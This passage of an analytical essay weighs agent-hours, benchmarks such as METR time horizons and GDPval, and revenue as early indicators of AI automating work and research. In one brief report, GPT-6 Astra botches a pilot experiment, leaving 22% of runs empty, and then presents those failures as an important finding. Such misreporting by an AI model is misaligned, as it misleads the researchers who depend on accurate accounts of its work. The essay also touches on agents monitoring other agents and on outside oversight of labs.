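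Employees have responded by doing more *meta-work*, which means directing and monitoring agents and building tools to track them. Its share of their interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22% in a year, and reached 29% among infrastructure staff. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, presents the 22% as a share of employees' time, which would be more meta-work because people also work outside Claude. Meetings grew too, by 20% for the median employee and by 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

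In the chaining model's terms, Anthropic has automated long stretches of work and now has to spend time on the handovers and checks between them. Some employees use one agent to review another's output or to sort other agents' requests by urgency. If that works, each person could manage many more agents without reading any faster. The share of checks that agents perform may therefore be a better early sign of the next jump in output than the number of agents.

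### Why the agent-hour ratios can't be compared

OpenAI and Anthropic counted different things, so the figures of 3.1 at OpenAI and 19 in Anthropic's research organisation do not show that Anthropic had automated six times as much research.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| People | Research organisation, including managers and infrastructure staff | Whole company (6 to 1) or research organisation (19 to 1) |
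| Agents | Those that researchers start, and the *subagents* that those agents start | Interactive agents that employees direct; fully autonomous agents left out |
| An agent's hours | Running time, with parallel agents added together | Working time of interactive agents |
| A person's hours | Workdays of eight hours | Employees' working hours |

The OpenAI and Anthropic figures also use different units. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly converts the 3.1 workdays into 24.8 agent-hours per human workday, but Anthropic's 19 is hours per hour. If OpenAI's researchers worked ten hours a day, 24.8 agent-hours per day would be only 2.5 agent-hours per human hour.

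A hypothetical day shows how much the definitions matter. A researcher works for eight hours and keeps four agent sessions open for six hours each. The agents are active for a fifth of that time and wait for the rest. Each agent starts two subagents that run for an hour. Overnight, an autonomous agent runs for ten hours.

| What counts | Agent-hours | Ratio to eight human hours |
|---|---|---|
| The four agents, active time only | 4.8 | 0.6 |
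| The same, plus subagents | 12.8 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus the overnight agent | 22.8 | 2.9 |
| The four agents, including waiting | 24 | 3.0 |
| Everything, including waiting | 42 | 5.3 |

The ratio varies almost ninefold, although the researcher's day is the same in every row. Anthropic's own figures have the same problem to a lesser degree. 华尔街见闻 reports that agents first did more work than employees in March 2026, counting autonomous and interactive agents together. Bot Mutiny's summary gives the date as May, which may refer to interactive agents alone.

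Even a perfectly standardised agent-hour would be an unreliable measure of how much work AI does. An agent might do in ten minutes what takes a person a day. A new model that did the same work twice as fast would halve the number of agent-hours, so the ratio could fall as AI improved. Running five agents on the same problem and discarding four of the answers would raise the ratio fivefold.

In February, METR (2026) tried a better unit, the time an experienced engineer would need to produce the agent's successful output. One model summarises the record of a session, and another estimates the human time, leaving out failed work and the effort of setting up subagents. If an agent runs for three hours and produces something an engineer could have written in one, the session counts as one hour. The estimates depend on a model's judgement and could be badly wrong for research that no person has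 tried, but they do measure work. Adding the researcher's review time would bring them close to a measure of productivity.

Within one company, the trend in agent-hours is more useful than the level. If OpenAI keeps its definition fixed, a rise from 3.1 to 5.7 in a few months means that its researchers are running many more agents, though not necessarily getting 1.8 times as much from them.

### Does Anthropic foreshadow other firms?

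Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator of how AI will change work and hiring across the economy. The 2025 staff study made a similar suggestion but warned that its findings probably didn't generalise to other organisations at the time. Anthropic would be a leading indicator only if its work and hiring changed before those of other firms, and for reasons that also apply to them.

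Its growth makes the hiring figures hard to apply to other firms. The junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and juniors' share of technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. If a technical department tripled from 100 people to 300 as those shares fell, it would go from 21 juniors to 42. If its yearly hiring also tripled, it would still hire the same number of juniors each year. An insurer with a constant staff and the same fall in the junior share of hires would hire two thirds fewer juniors.

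Dilution is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's advertisements for junior technical roles fell sharply after December 2025. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they were hiring fewer people because of AI. Hochstein notes that managers now care less about specialised knowledge and more about judgement and autonomy, which they don't yet trust agents to supply.

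Growth also creates other work for employees to move into. One design team at Anthropic wrote short texts for the company's website until the spring, when it started having AI write them. The team then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month in 2026 than in 2025. Anthropic therefore seems close to the case in the growth formulas where displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. A shrinking insurer with specialised adjusters would be much further from that case.

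Anthropic also differs from other firms in its access to AI. Its staff can use new models before customers can, and they don't have to justify each agent as a purchase. For an insurer, $600 a day per adjuster is more than most adjusters earn. Early access might give Anthropic a lead of some months over its customers, but the low price to its own staff could lead to uses that other firms wouldn't copy unless the price of a given level of ability fell.

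Anthropic apparently didn't move first on junior hiring. In the payroll study, young workers in exposed occupations began to lose ground after late 2022, but Anthropic's core technical teams began to discuss needing fewer juniors only in January 2026. Anthropic was late if AI caused the early decline, but if the study's critics are right that it didn't, Anthropic may still be early for the part that AI causes.

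The evidence on productivity is more favourable. Anthropic's engineers reported their 50% gain about half a year before the technical workers in METR's survey reported gains of roughly that size or larger, which would fit a lead of that length. However, both results are self-reported, the questions differed, and METR's respondents used AI more heavily than most workers. No similar gain has appeared in the wider economy, where most executives saw no effect.

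In its interviews with business customers, Anthropic found that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it, much as Anthropic has done itself. This is some evidence that the pattern spreads, but it is not fully independent, because three of the four researchers behind the October study also ran the interviews. The evidence is most convincing for software work. Claims handling involves regulators, old computer systems and policyholder complaints, so Anthropic's experience gives only a rough idea of what could happen there and is a poor guide to timing.

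### Self-reporting and research progress

Both companies have reasons to make AI's work look good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Guardian quoted researchers who questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's study, which appeared weeks before the company was expected to go public. OpenAI reused the 3.1 figure in an essay about what businesses could gain by buying more AI. The companies also have reasons to play down AI's work, since news that AI is replacing junior staff or escaping supervision can bring regulation. Publishing the intervention rate and the 80% waiting time didn't obviously help sales, but each company still chose which figures to publish and when.

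The larger problem is that most of the figures count activity. The State of AI reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase in May 2026, but warns against treating that as a measure of how many engineers have changed how they work. The figure doesn't measure research progress either. Code on GitHub surged while new software versions rose only modestly, so five times as many commits at Anthropic could mean much faster or only slightly faster research. Hochstein points out that the study never examines whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

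OpenAI expects research to speed up by less than the increases it reports in code and experiments, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown a great deal since 2025, so some of the extra experiments would have happened without agents.

A more direct test is whether models improve faster than they used to. METR (2026) pointed out in July that this is a lagging measure, because the acceleration is visible only after a finished model has the new abilities. Attributing the acceleration to AI also requires subtracting the contributions of human researchers and larger training runs. Data on research tasks are available earlier but aren't a reliable guide to overall progress.

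Outside evaluators with access to a company's records might connect the two. METR tried to do this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure which were correct.

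Anthropic now plans to have evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They could verify the 26% and later readings of the index. More access won't resolve ambiguous evidence, so a company could also run an experiment. It could give each new model to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few weeks before the rest, and have evaluators who don't know which teams had early access judge the resulting research. Random assignment would keep adoption from depending on which teams happened to be starting a big project.

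## Benchmark scores as an early indicator

Outsiders can judge whether a company's models are improving faster by testing each new model themselves, often within days of its release and without the company's records. A benchmark can show an ability before any insurer has had time to try it on a claim. Researchers can run the same test on every model for years, with far less help from firms than a survey requires. Some scores have also followed steady trends, which makes a change of speed easy to notice.

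The best-known trend is in METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

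Benchmark scores can show capabilities accelerating, which counts of agent-hours or commits can't, and they seem to have given a warning already. In its October assessment of Anthropic, METR used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably explained most of the acceleration.

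The acceleration may not extend to all kinds of work, though. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Companies had targeted both subjects in training, and software can check answers in both.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and has skilled people do them to find out how long each one takes. A model then attempts every task around eight times, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

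Log-odds of success = a − b × log₁₀(human time)

The log-odds are zero when success and failure are equally likely, so the time horizon is the human time at which the right-hand side equals zero. The slope *b* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *a* is 2.16 and *b* is 1.08, with time in minutes, the horizon is 100 minutes. The model would succeed on 75% of ten-minute tasks and on 25% of tasks that take a person 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. It would reach 80% success only on tasks of about five minutes, so the time horizon is not the time for which a model can safely work alone.

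Horizons grew faster than expected early in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a median forecast of 24 hours for the end of the year, made when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon, at about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, already reached about 12 hours.

METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding.

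METR warns in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Only five of the 228 tasks in its older suite take people 16 hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, when METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could say only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Running such a test is still fairly cheap, but longer tasks are expensive to add because people have to do them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars.

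For early warning, the time horizon's doubling time matters more than its length, and it is also the more robust estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested possibility is that METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, who finished them faster than most professionals would. If so, recent horizons are too short and the true growth has been even faster.

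A harder problem is that equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another, so they can't be used to measure how fast AI is progressing. Measuring task length in hours doesn't avoid this problem, even though an hour is a fixed unit. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

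METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024. Models probably crossed the easy stretch of the scale around then, which could account for part of that acceleration. The scale can't explain the rise in time horizon from five to 12 hours in early 2026, because Fithian found that difficulty increases steadily with the logarithm of time above 30 minutes.

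### Tests built from ordinary jobs

Claims handling has little in common with METR's software tasks, and time horizons differ greatly between kinds of work. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, though they were growing at about the same rate.

OpenAI's GDPval covers more of the economy. It compares models' output with work by professionals in 44 US occupations. OpenAI published it in 2025, and by early February 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched the experts. Models are also close to the maximum score on harder tests in other fields. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. Once a score is that high, even a very large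 acceleration in AI progress would barely raise it, so a benchmark may be useful as an indicator for less than a year.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of AI on ordinary tasks. It examines whether AI's ability at each group of tasks improves suddenly or gradually. In a *crashing wave*, models quickly go from nearly always failing at a set of tasks to nearly always succeeding. In a *rising tide*, they get somewhat better at almost everything at once.

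Mertens and colleagues took 6,648 O\*NET tasks that are at least partly text-based and on which GPT-4 estimated a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote 12,078 concrete examples of these tasks and gave each to five of 41 models. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would judge them. A score of 7 or more meant the manager could use the answer without edits.

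Across all the models, 60% of answers reached that level. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Pass rates ranged from 50% for legal tasks to 69% for installation and repair tasks, which covered only the paperwork.

The gains looked like a rising tide, with newer models improving by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Longer tasks were only slightly harder for the models. The slope *b* was 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's original data. If a model succeeds 60% of the time at one task length, its success rate on tasks ten times as long would be 34% with METR's slope and 53% with the flatter one. Frontier models' success rate on tasks of an hour and a half rose from 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% by the third quarter of 2025.

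Comparing doubling times between benchmarks also requires their slopes, because on a flatter slope each doubling of task length corresponds to a smaller gain in success. Here, the length of task that frontier models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's four months. But on this flatter slope, each doubling corresponds to a rise of only about two percentage points in success, or eight to ten points a year, compared with about eight points per doubling at METR's slope.

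The study's design may have made long tasks look easier than they are. Every prompt contained all the information the model needed, and gathering that information may account for much of a long task's length. An adjuster who spends two days on a disputed claim probably spends most of that time getting documents and answers from other people. Mertens and colleagues also told the models to answer in at most 700 words. They argue that this limit can't explain the flat slope, because it would have hurt models most on long tasks. They also argue that errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain the slope.

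At the measured pace, the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years, and frontier models would succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call that an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. However, their data end just before METR found that the pace of progress doubled. If the failure rate also began to fall twice as fast, it would halve every 1.1 to 1.4 years. In Davidson's median takeoff, the share of tasks left to people halves about once a year. The comparison makes AI look more capable than it is, because giving an acceptable answer to a tidy prompt requires much less than being able to readily automate a task. But it shows how much a takeoff forecast depends on the most recent year of data.

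Gradual gains in success also don't guarantee gradual changes at work, as the sudden switch to AI in the five-task insurance claim showed.

### Work that a client or employer would accept

The Remote Labor Index uses a stricter standard. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 real freelance projects, worth $144,000 in total, in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's.

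When the benchmark launched, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8% eight months later, so the pass rate doubled about every three months. Over the same period, the share of projects that AI could not do fell only from 97.5% to 84.2%, so the same results can be read as explosive growth or slow progress. The growth formula depends on the share AI cannot do, but the pass rate gives earlier notice of change.

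In February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch's own work, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each attempt, and forecast when an agent would produce something good enough to use.

| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the web interface of a complex economic model | A working site with wrong predictions and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
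| Write a newsletter article from supplied data, with two rounds of comments | Readable, but with so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | Main text copied to one site, with invented footnotes | 10% | Mid-2028 |

The last task is about two hours of tedious copying, and Ho was surprised that it was hard for AI. He used METR's trend to forecast the first task but had no trend to follow for the article, so his date for the article is closer to a guess. He also didn't expect to lose his job once AI could do all three tasks, because he would move on to whatever AI still did badly.

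Epoch later turned this into a regular test on a larger set of its tasks. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models were better at coding and data analysis than at judgement. Fable 5.1, for example, produced a cluttered chart even though it had many of Epoch's graphics to learn from. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for an employee's work.

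Unlike self-contained tasks, these tests require the model to find the relevant context, use several tools and satisfy an employer's unwritten preferences. They also show why an average score can mislead. Work that meets 65% of the criteria may save an employee some time, but someone still has to find and fix what fails the other 35%. An employer hands a task over to the model only when no one has to make those repairs.

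One task, making basic charts, did cross that line. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed the task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test difficult, but it also holds the average score down. If Epoch kept replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the leading score could stay at 65% for years while AI took over most of the organisation's original work. The number of tasks removed would be a better early indicator than the score, but it would have to come from other organisations as well as Epoch, a small research group whose staff also do the grading.

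### Tests aimed at AI research

The feedback loop between AI and AI research depends partly on whether models can choose worthwhile experiments, because the number of chips limits how many they can run. In tests of research judgement included in its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment for Epoch, it set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models.

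METR has also proposed a way to measure research without human graders. Its *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. Agents tend to achieve more than people on the same small budget but less on a large one, because they run out of ideas sooner.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that each 1% gain in speed took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. If an agent finds improvements worth 1.2% for its first $1,000 and then nothing more, its expenditure horizon is $3,000, because a person would need to spend that much to achieve the same gain.

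The measured horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with the total people had spent on the contest. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these horizons are out of date.

Expenditure horizons improve on time horizons by including the cost of experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the spending in most of METR's runs, and by counting partial improvements instead of only success or failure. They also have a natural end point, when agents are better value than people at every budget and the curves for agents and people no longer cross. METR notes that if this held across frontier research, many definitions would count AI research as automated. Several measurements on the way to that point would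 be a useful warning, provided that companies hadn't trained their models on the contest.

### A long lead or a wrong signal

GDPval's high scores may have come well before any large economic effect because models can do the work but firms are slow to adopt them. In that case, the scores are an early indicator. But if the delay is because models can't do the work in the form that firms need, the scores measured some other ability and don't indicate that a large effect is coming.

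Epoch's tests help to separate these explanations. Epoch studies AI, is keen to use it, and needs no regulator's permission to automate a chart, yet it still rejected the models' work months after they had matched the experts on GDPval. Slow adoption can't explain that, so at least part of the delay in 2026 came from the models' lack of ability. Epoch began to hand over the chart task once a model was good enough, which suggests that the remaining delay can be short. An insurer would take longer, but its adoption delay should also be measured from when a model can do the work, not from when models matched experts on GDPval.

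Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts of a fast takeoff rest on the wrong data. He compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those based on OpenAI's figures and 41 times as long as those based on Google's.

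The gap is real but probably smaller than it sounds. If success at OpenAI depends on task length as weakly as Mertens and colleagues found, a model that succeeds 73% of the time instead of 80% would have an 80% horizon about 33 times shorter, so a modest shortfall in reliability would look like an enormous one in ability. Naam's comparison is good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of project a company can delegate. It is weaker evidence about the speed of progress. A trend in success rates on the same internal tasks would be better evidence of that.

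The useful lead may be the time it takes models to get from one kind of test to a more realistic one.

| Test | What counts as success | Best reported result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, top tier | The correct answer to a set problem | 98% |
| GDPval | Work that matches a professional's | Matched experts by February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | A project that a client would accept | 15.8% of projects |
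| Epoch's own tasks | Work that meets the standard for employees | 65% of criteria in October 2026 |

If models took two years to go from matching experts on GDPval to passing most of the freelance projects, and then only six months to meet employers' own standards, the shrinking interval would be a warning that effects on work were close. Anyone using intervals this way should write down the lengths they expect beforehand, as Ho did with dates and probabilities for three tasks. Otherwise, when a high score isn't followed by effects on work, they can always say the lead time is long rather than count the score as a false alarm.

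Even a good series of tests covers only the models that outsiders can access. METR's November results, for example, are for public models. If a company keeps its strongest system for its own research, early warning will depend on whether the company lets outsiders test that system.

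## Revenue as an early indicator

The best reason to watch AI companies' revenue is that customers pay only for what they expect to be useful. An insurer that buys AI chooses the tasks, decides what counts as success, and pays for the result, whereas in a benchmark the people who write it choose the tasks and define success.

Revenue also adds up every paid use of AI in a single unit. Nobody has to match the work to an O\*NET task, so a new kind of work counts from the first sale, and the measure has no maximum. Revenue is harder to inflate than a usage claim because a company needs customers to raise its sales, whereas it can raise its agent-hours by running more agents. Anthropic published its latest figures in the prospectus for its November stock market listing, where a false number could bring lawsuits.

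Sales may react quickly to better models. *Anthropic's S-1 in charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are at most six months old. But some of that revenue must come from existing customers who switched to the newest version for the same work, so the percentage overstates how much new work each model brings in.

### Booked and annualised revenue

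*Booked revenue* is what a company earned in a past period under its accounting rules. *Annualised revenue*, or the run rate, projects a recent period's sales over a whole year. A company that sells $4 billion in a month has a run rate of $48 billion. The run rate is more up to date, but an unusually good month can inflate it.

The booked figures below come from *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) for OpenAI and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) for Anthropic. The run rates come from *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) and *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (TMTPost, 2026).

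| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Booked revenue, July–September 2026 | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Compared with the previous quarter | up nearly 50% | up 47% |
| Compared with a year earlier | nearly 3 times | 12 times |
| Latest run rate | about $50 billion (end of November) | about $81 billion (end of October) |
| Recent change in run rate | roughly flat over two months | up $10 billion in one month |

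Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter, a pace at which it doubles every 2.3 months. At the third quarter's pace, it doubles every 5.4 months. An analyst who watched only Anthropic's sales would have seen a sharp slowdown in a year when, by METR's estimate, its models' capabilities advanced twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames the weak quarter mostly on competition, since customers disliked several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Competition would explain which company got the sales, but it has little to do with how many tasks AI can do.

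Run rates can also be badly wrong. On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) gave the figure as $50 billion. OpenAI calculates the figure by combining its income from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage, according to Landymore's *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it does the calculation.

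Even booked revenue isn't fully comparable, because the two companies have historically calculated it differently. For example, if a customer pays $100 for a model through a cloud platform and the platform keeps $20, the AI company might record $100 or $80, depending on the contract and the accounting rules. Growth within one company is safer to use than a comparison between companies, as long as the company's accounting method stays the same.

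### Price times quantity

When customers pay per completed task, revenue is the price per task multiplied by the number of tasks completed. Only the number of tasks matters as an indicator of automation. Suppose an insurer makes 40,000 coverage decisions a year and buys some of them from an AI company.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage decisions that AI makes | 10,000 | 20,000 |
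| Share of all the insurer's decisions | 25% | 50% |
| Price per decision | $4 | $1 |
| AI company's revenue | $40,000 | $20,000 |

The price has fallen by three quarters and the number of automated decisions has doubled, so revenue has halved. To earn $40,000 again at the new price, the AI company would have to automate all 40,000 decisions. After that, its revenue from this task could grow only if the insurer had more claims or paid more per decision.

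The ceiling is less strict across a whole economy, because demand for a task rises when its price falls. But spending on a task that becomes very cheap can still shrink as a share of all spending, as it did for computers. A fast takeoff with fierce price competition could therefore produce disappointing sales.

So far, the growth in quantity has outweighed the fall in prices. According to Anthropic's filing, price reductions and contractual discounts reduced its revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Without them, revenue would have grown 52% instead of 47%.

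The price of a *completed task* may have fallen much further, however. OpenAI's finance chief wrote in September that customers care about the completed task and that better models need fewer attempts to finish it. If a model that used to need four attempts now needs one, the price per task falls by three quarters even if list prices stay the same. The $600 million probably leaves out most of these savings.

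The supply of chips provides some evidence on quantity. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as usually measured grew 2.6-fold. The estimate is useful because price cuts don't affect it, but it measures what the chips could do, not how much they are used. A more efficient model can also complete more tasks on the same chips.

AI companies could help separate price from quantity by publishing what it costs customers to complete a fixed set of tasks to a fixed standard. Outsiders could then divide revenue by that price to estimate quantity. Statisticians use a similar method for the whole economy, pricing a fixed basket of goods every month. The set of tasks would need regular updating as customers moved to harder work.

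### Comparing revenue with wages

OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest revenue run rates add up to about $131 billion. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis puts American wages and salaries at roughly $13 trillion a year, so the two companies' revenue equals about 1% of the US wage bill. Both companies sell worldwide, though, and their revenue is under 0.3% of the roughly $50 trillion that Davidson's figures imply for all human labour.

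It is tempting to conclude that AI has replaced 1% of American labour, or 0.3% of the world's. Getting from revenue to replaced labour takes two more numbers:

Share of labour replaced = (revenue ÷ wage bill) × *r* × (wage cost of a task ÷ AI's price for it)

Here *r* is the share of AI revenue that pays for work people would otherwise have done. If *r* is a half and AI costs a tenth of the wages for the same work, revenue equal to 1% of total wages corresponds to 5% of labour. If *r* is a fifth and AI costs half the wages, the same revenue corresponds to 0.4%.

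Nobody has good economy-wide estimates of either number. Much AI use is personal, and some of the rest is for work that nobody would have done otherwise, so *r* could be well below one. But the $131 billion excludes other AI companies' revenue and all the work people do with free versions.

The ratio can also move the wrong way. In the insurer's case, AI's revenue as a percentage of wages would halve while the share of decisions AI made doubled, unless wages fell too. If the insurer moved its adjusters to other tasks at the same pay, its wage bill wouldn't change. For the same reason, Davidson's rough check for 2023, which inferred the share of tasks AI could do from the size of the AI market, becomes less reliable as prices fall.

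### What else moves revenue

Revenue from businesses would be a better indicator of automation inside firms than total revenue. OpenAI says its enterprise run rate doubled in the third quarter, when its total revenue rose by about half. Business customers' share of that total passed half in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). Much of the rest comes from consumer subscriptions, and advertising is growing. OpenAI found that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month, but a fixed monthly fee doesn't rise with use. Advertising revenue depends on how many people advertisers can reach, and could double without AI automating any more tasks.

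Prices may also be lower than the cost of the work. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from its operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, Landymore reports. That loss includes research, so it doesn't prove that OpenAI loses money on each sale. But if investors are paying for part of customers' usage, some firms will have automated tasks that they would take back at full price. If OpenAI raised its prices, revenue could rise while the number of automated tasks fell. Anthropic's prices look easier to sustain, since it made an adjusted operating margin of 15% in the same quarter, before stock-based pay and charitable charges.

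Other spending is experimental. A firm that gives every department a budget for trying AI pays the same amount whether or not AI takes over any work. About half of AI-using firms told the Census Bureau that AI had no effect on their employees' tasks, but their spending still counts as revenue for AI companies.

Some of the money also circulates among AI companies and their suppliers. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company books $10 billion in sales although no outside customer has bought anything. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, notes that Amazon and Alphabet both have billions of dollars at stake in Anthropic and also rent computing power to it.

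This inflates suppliers' revenue more than AI companies'. In the example, the AI company's sales don't change, and they would rise only if money came back as purchases of its models, for instance from a start-up that spends its investors' money on Claude. The practical risk is double-counting when adding up revenue across the industry. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, well over half its revenue. A total that included Anthropic, its cloud suppliers and the makers of their chips would count some dollars three times.

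The most serious weakness of revenue as an indicator of takeoff is that it leaves out AI that companies don't sell. A model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers brings in no revenue, however much it speeds up their work. OpenAI's revenue run rate was about the same at the end of November as two months earlier, but its researchers' use of agents nearly doubled between August and November.

Research and customers also compete for the same chips. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails. A company that believed this would have good reason to move chips from customers to research once its models became good enough, which would slow its revenue growth just as its research sped up. A badly received product would slow growth too. Reporters blame the reception of GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's flat autumn,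 and there is no sign of another cause, but outsiders couldn't distinguish between the two explanations from revenue alone.

### How predictable revenue and benchmarks were

To recognise an acceleration, an analyst needs a reasonable idea of what would have happened without one. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with actual outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Some forecasts came from superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and others from *AI 2027*, a scenario of an especially fast takeoff.

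| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, combined run rate (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July |
| Largest AI company's run rate (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | about $65 billion |
| Leading AI companies' run rate (Todd) | $225 billion by the end of 2026 | about $131 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn |
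| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |

Revenue reached the superforecasters' figure at least five months early. Todd's own forecast was probably too high, as he acknowledges, although revenue may still fall within his range. To reach his forecast on their own, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to increase their combined run rate by more than 70% by the end of December. On FrontierMath, models came close to Todd's 2030 forecast more than three years early, even though he had been more optimistic than most. Revenue was therefore more predictable than FrontierMath scores, with forecasts off by months rather than years and in both directions.

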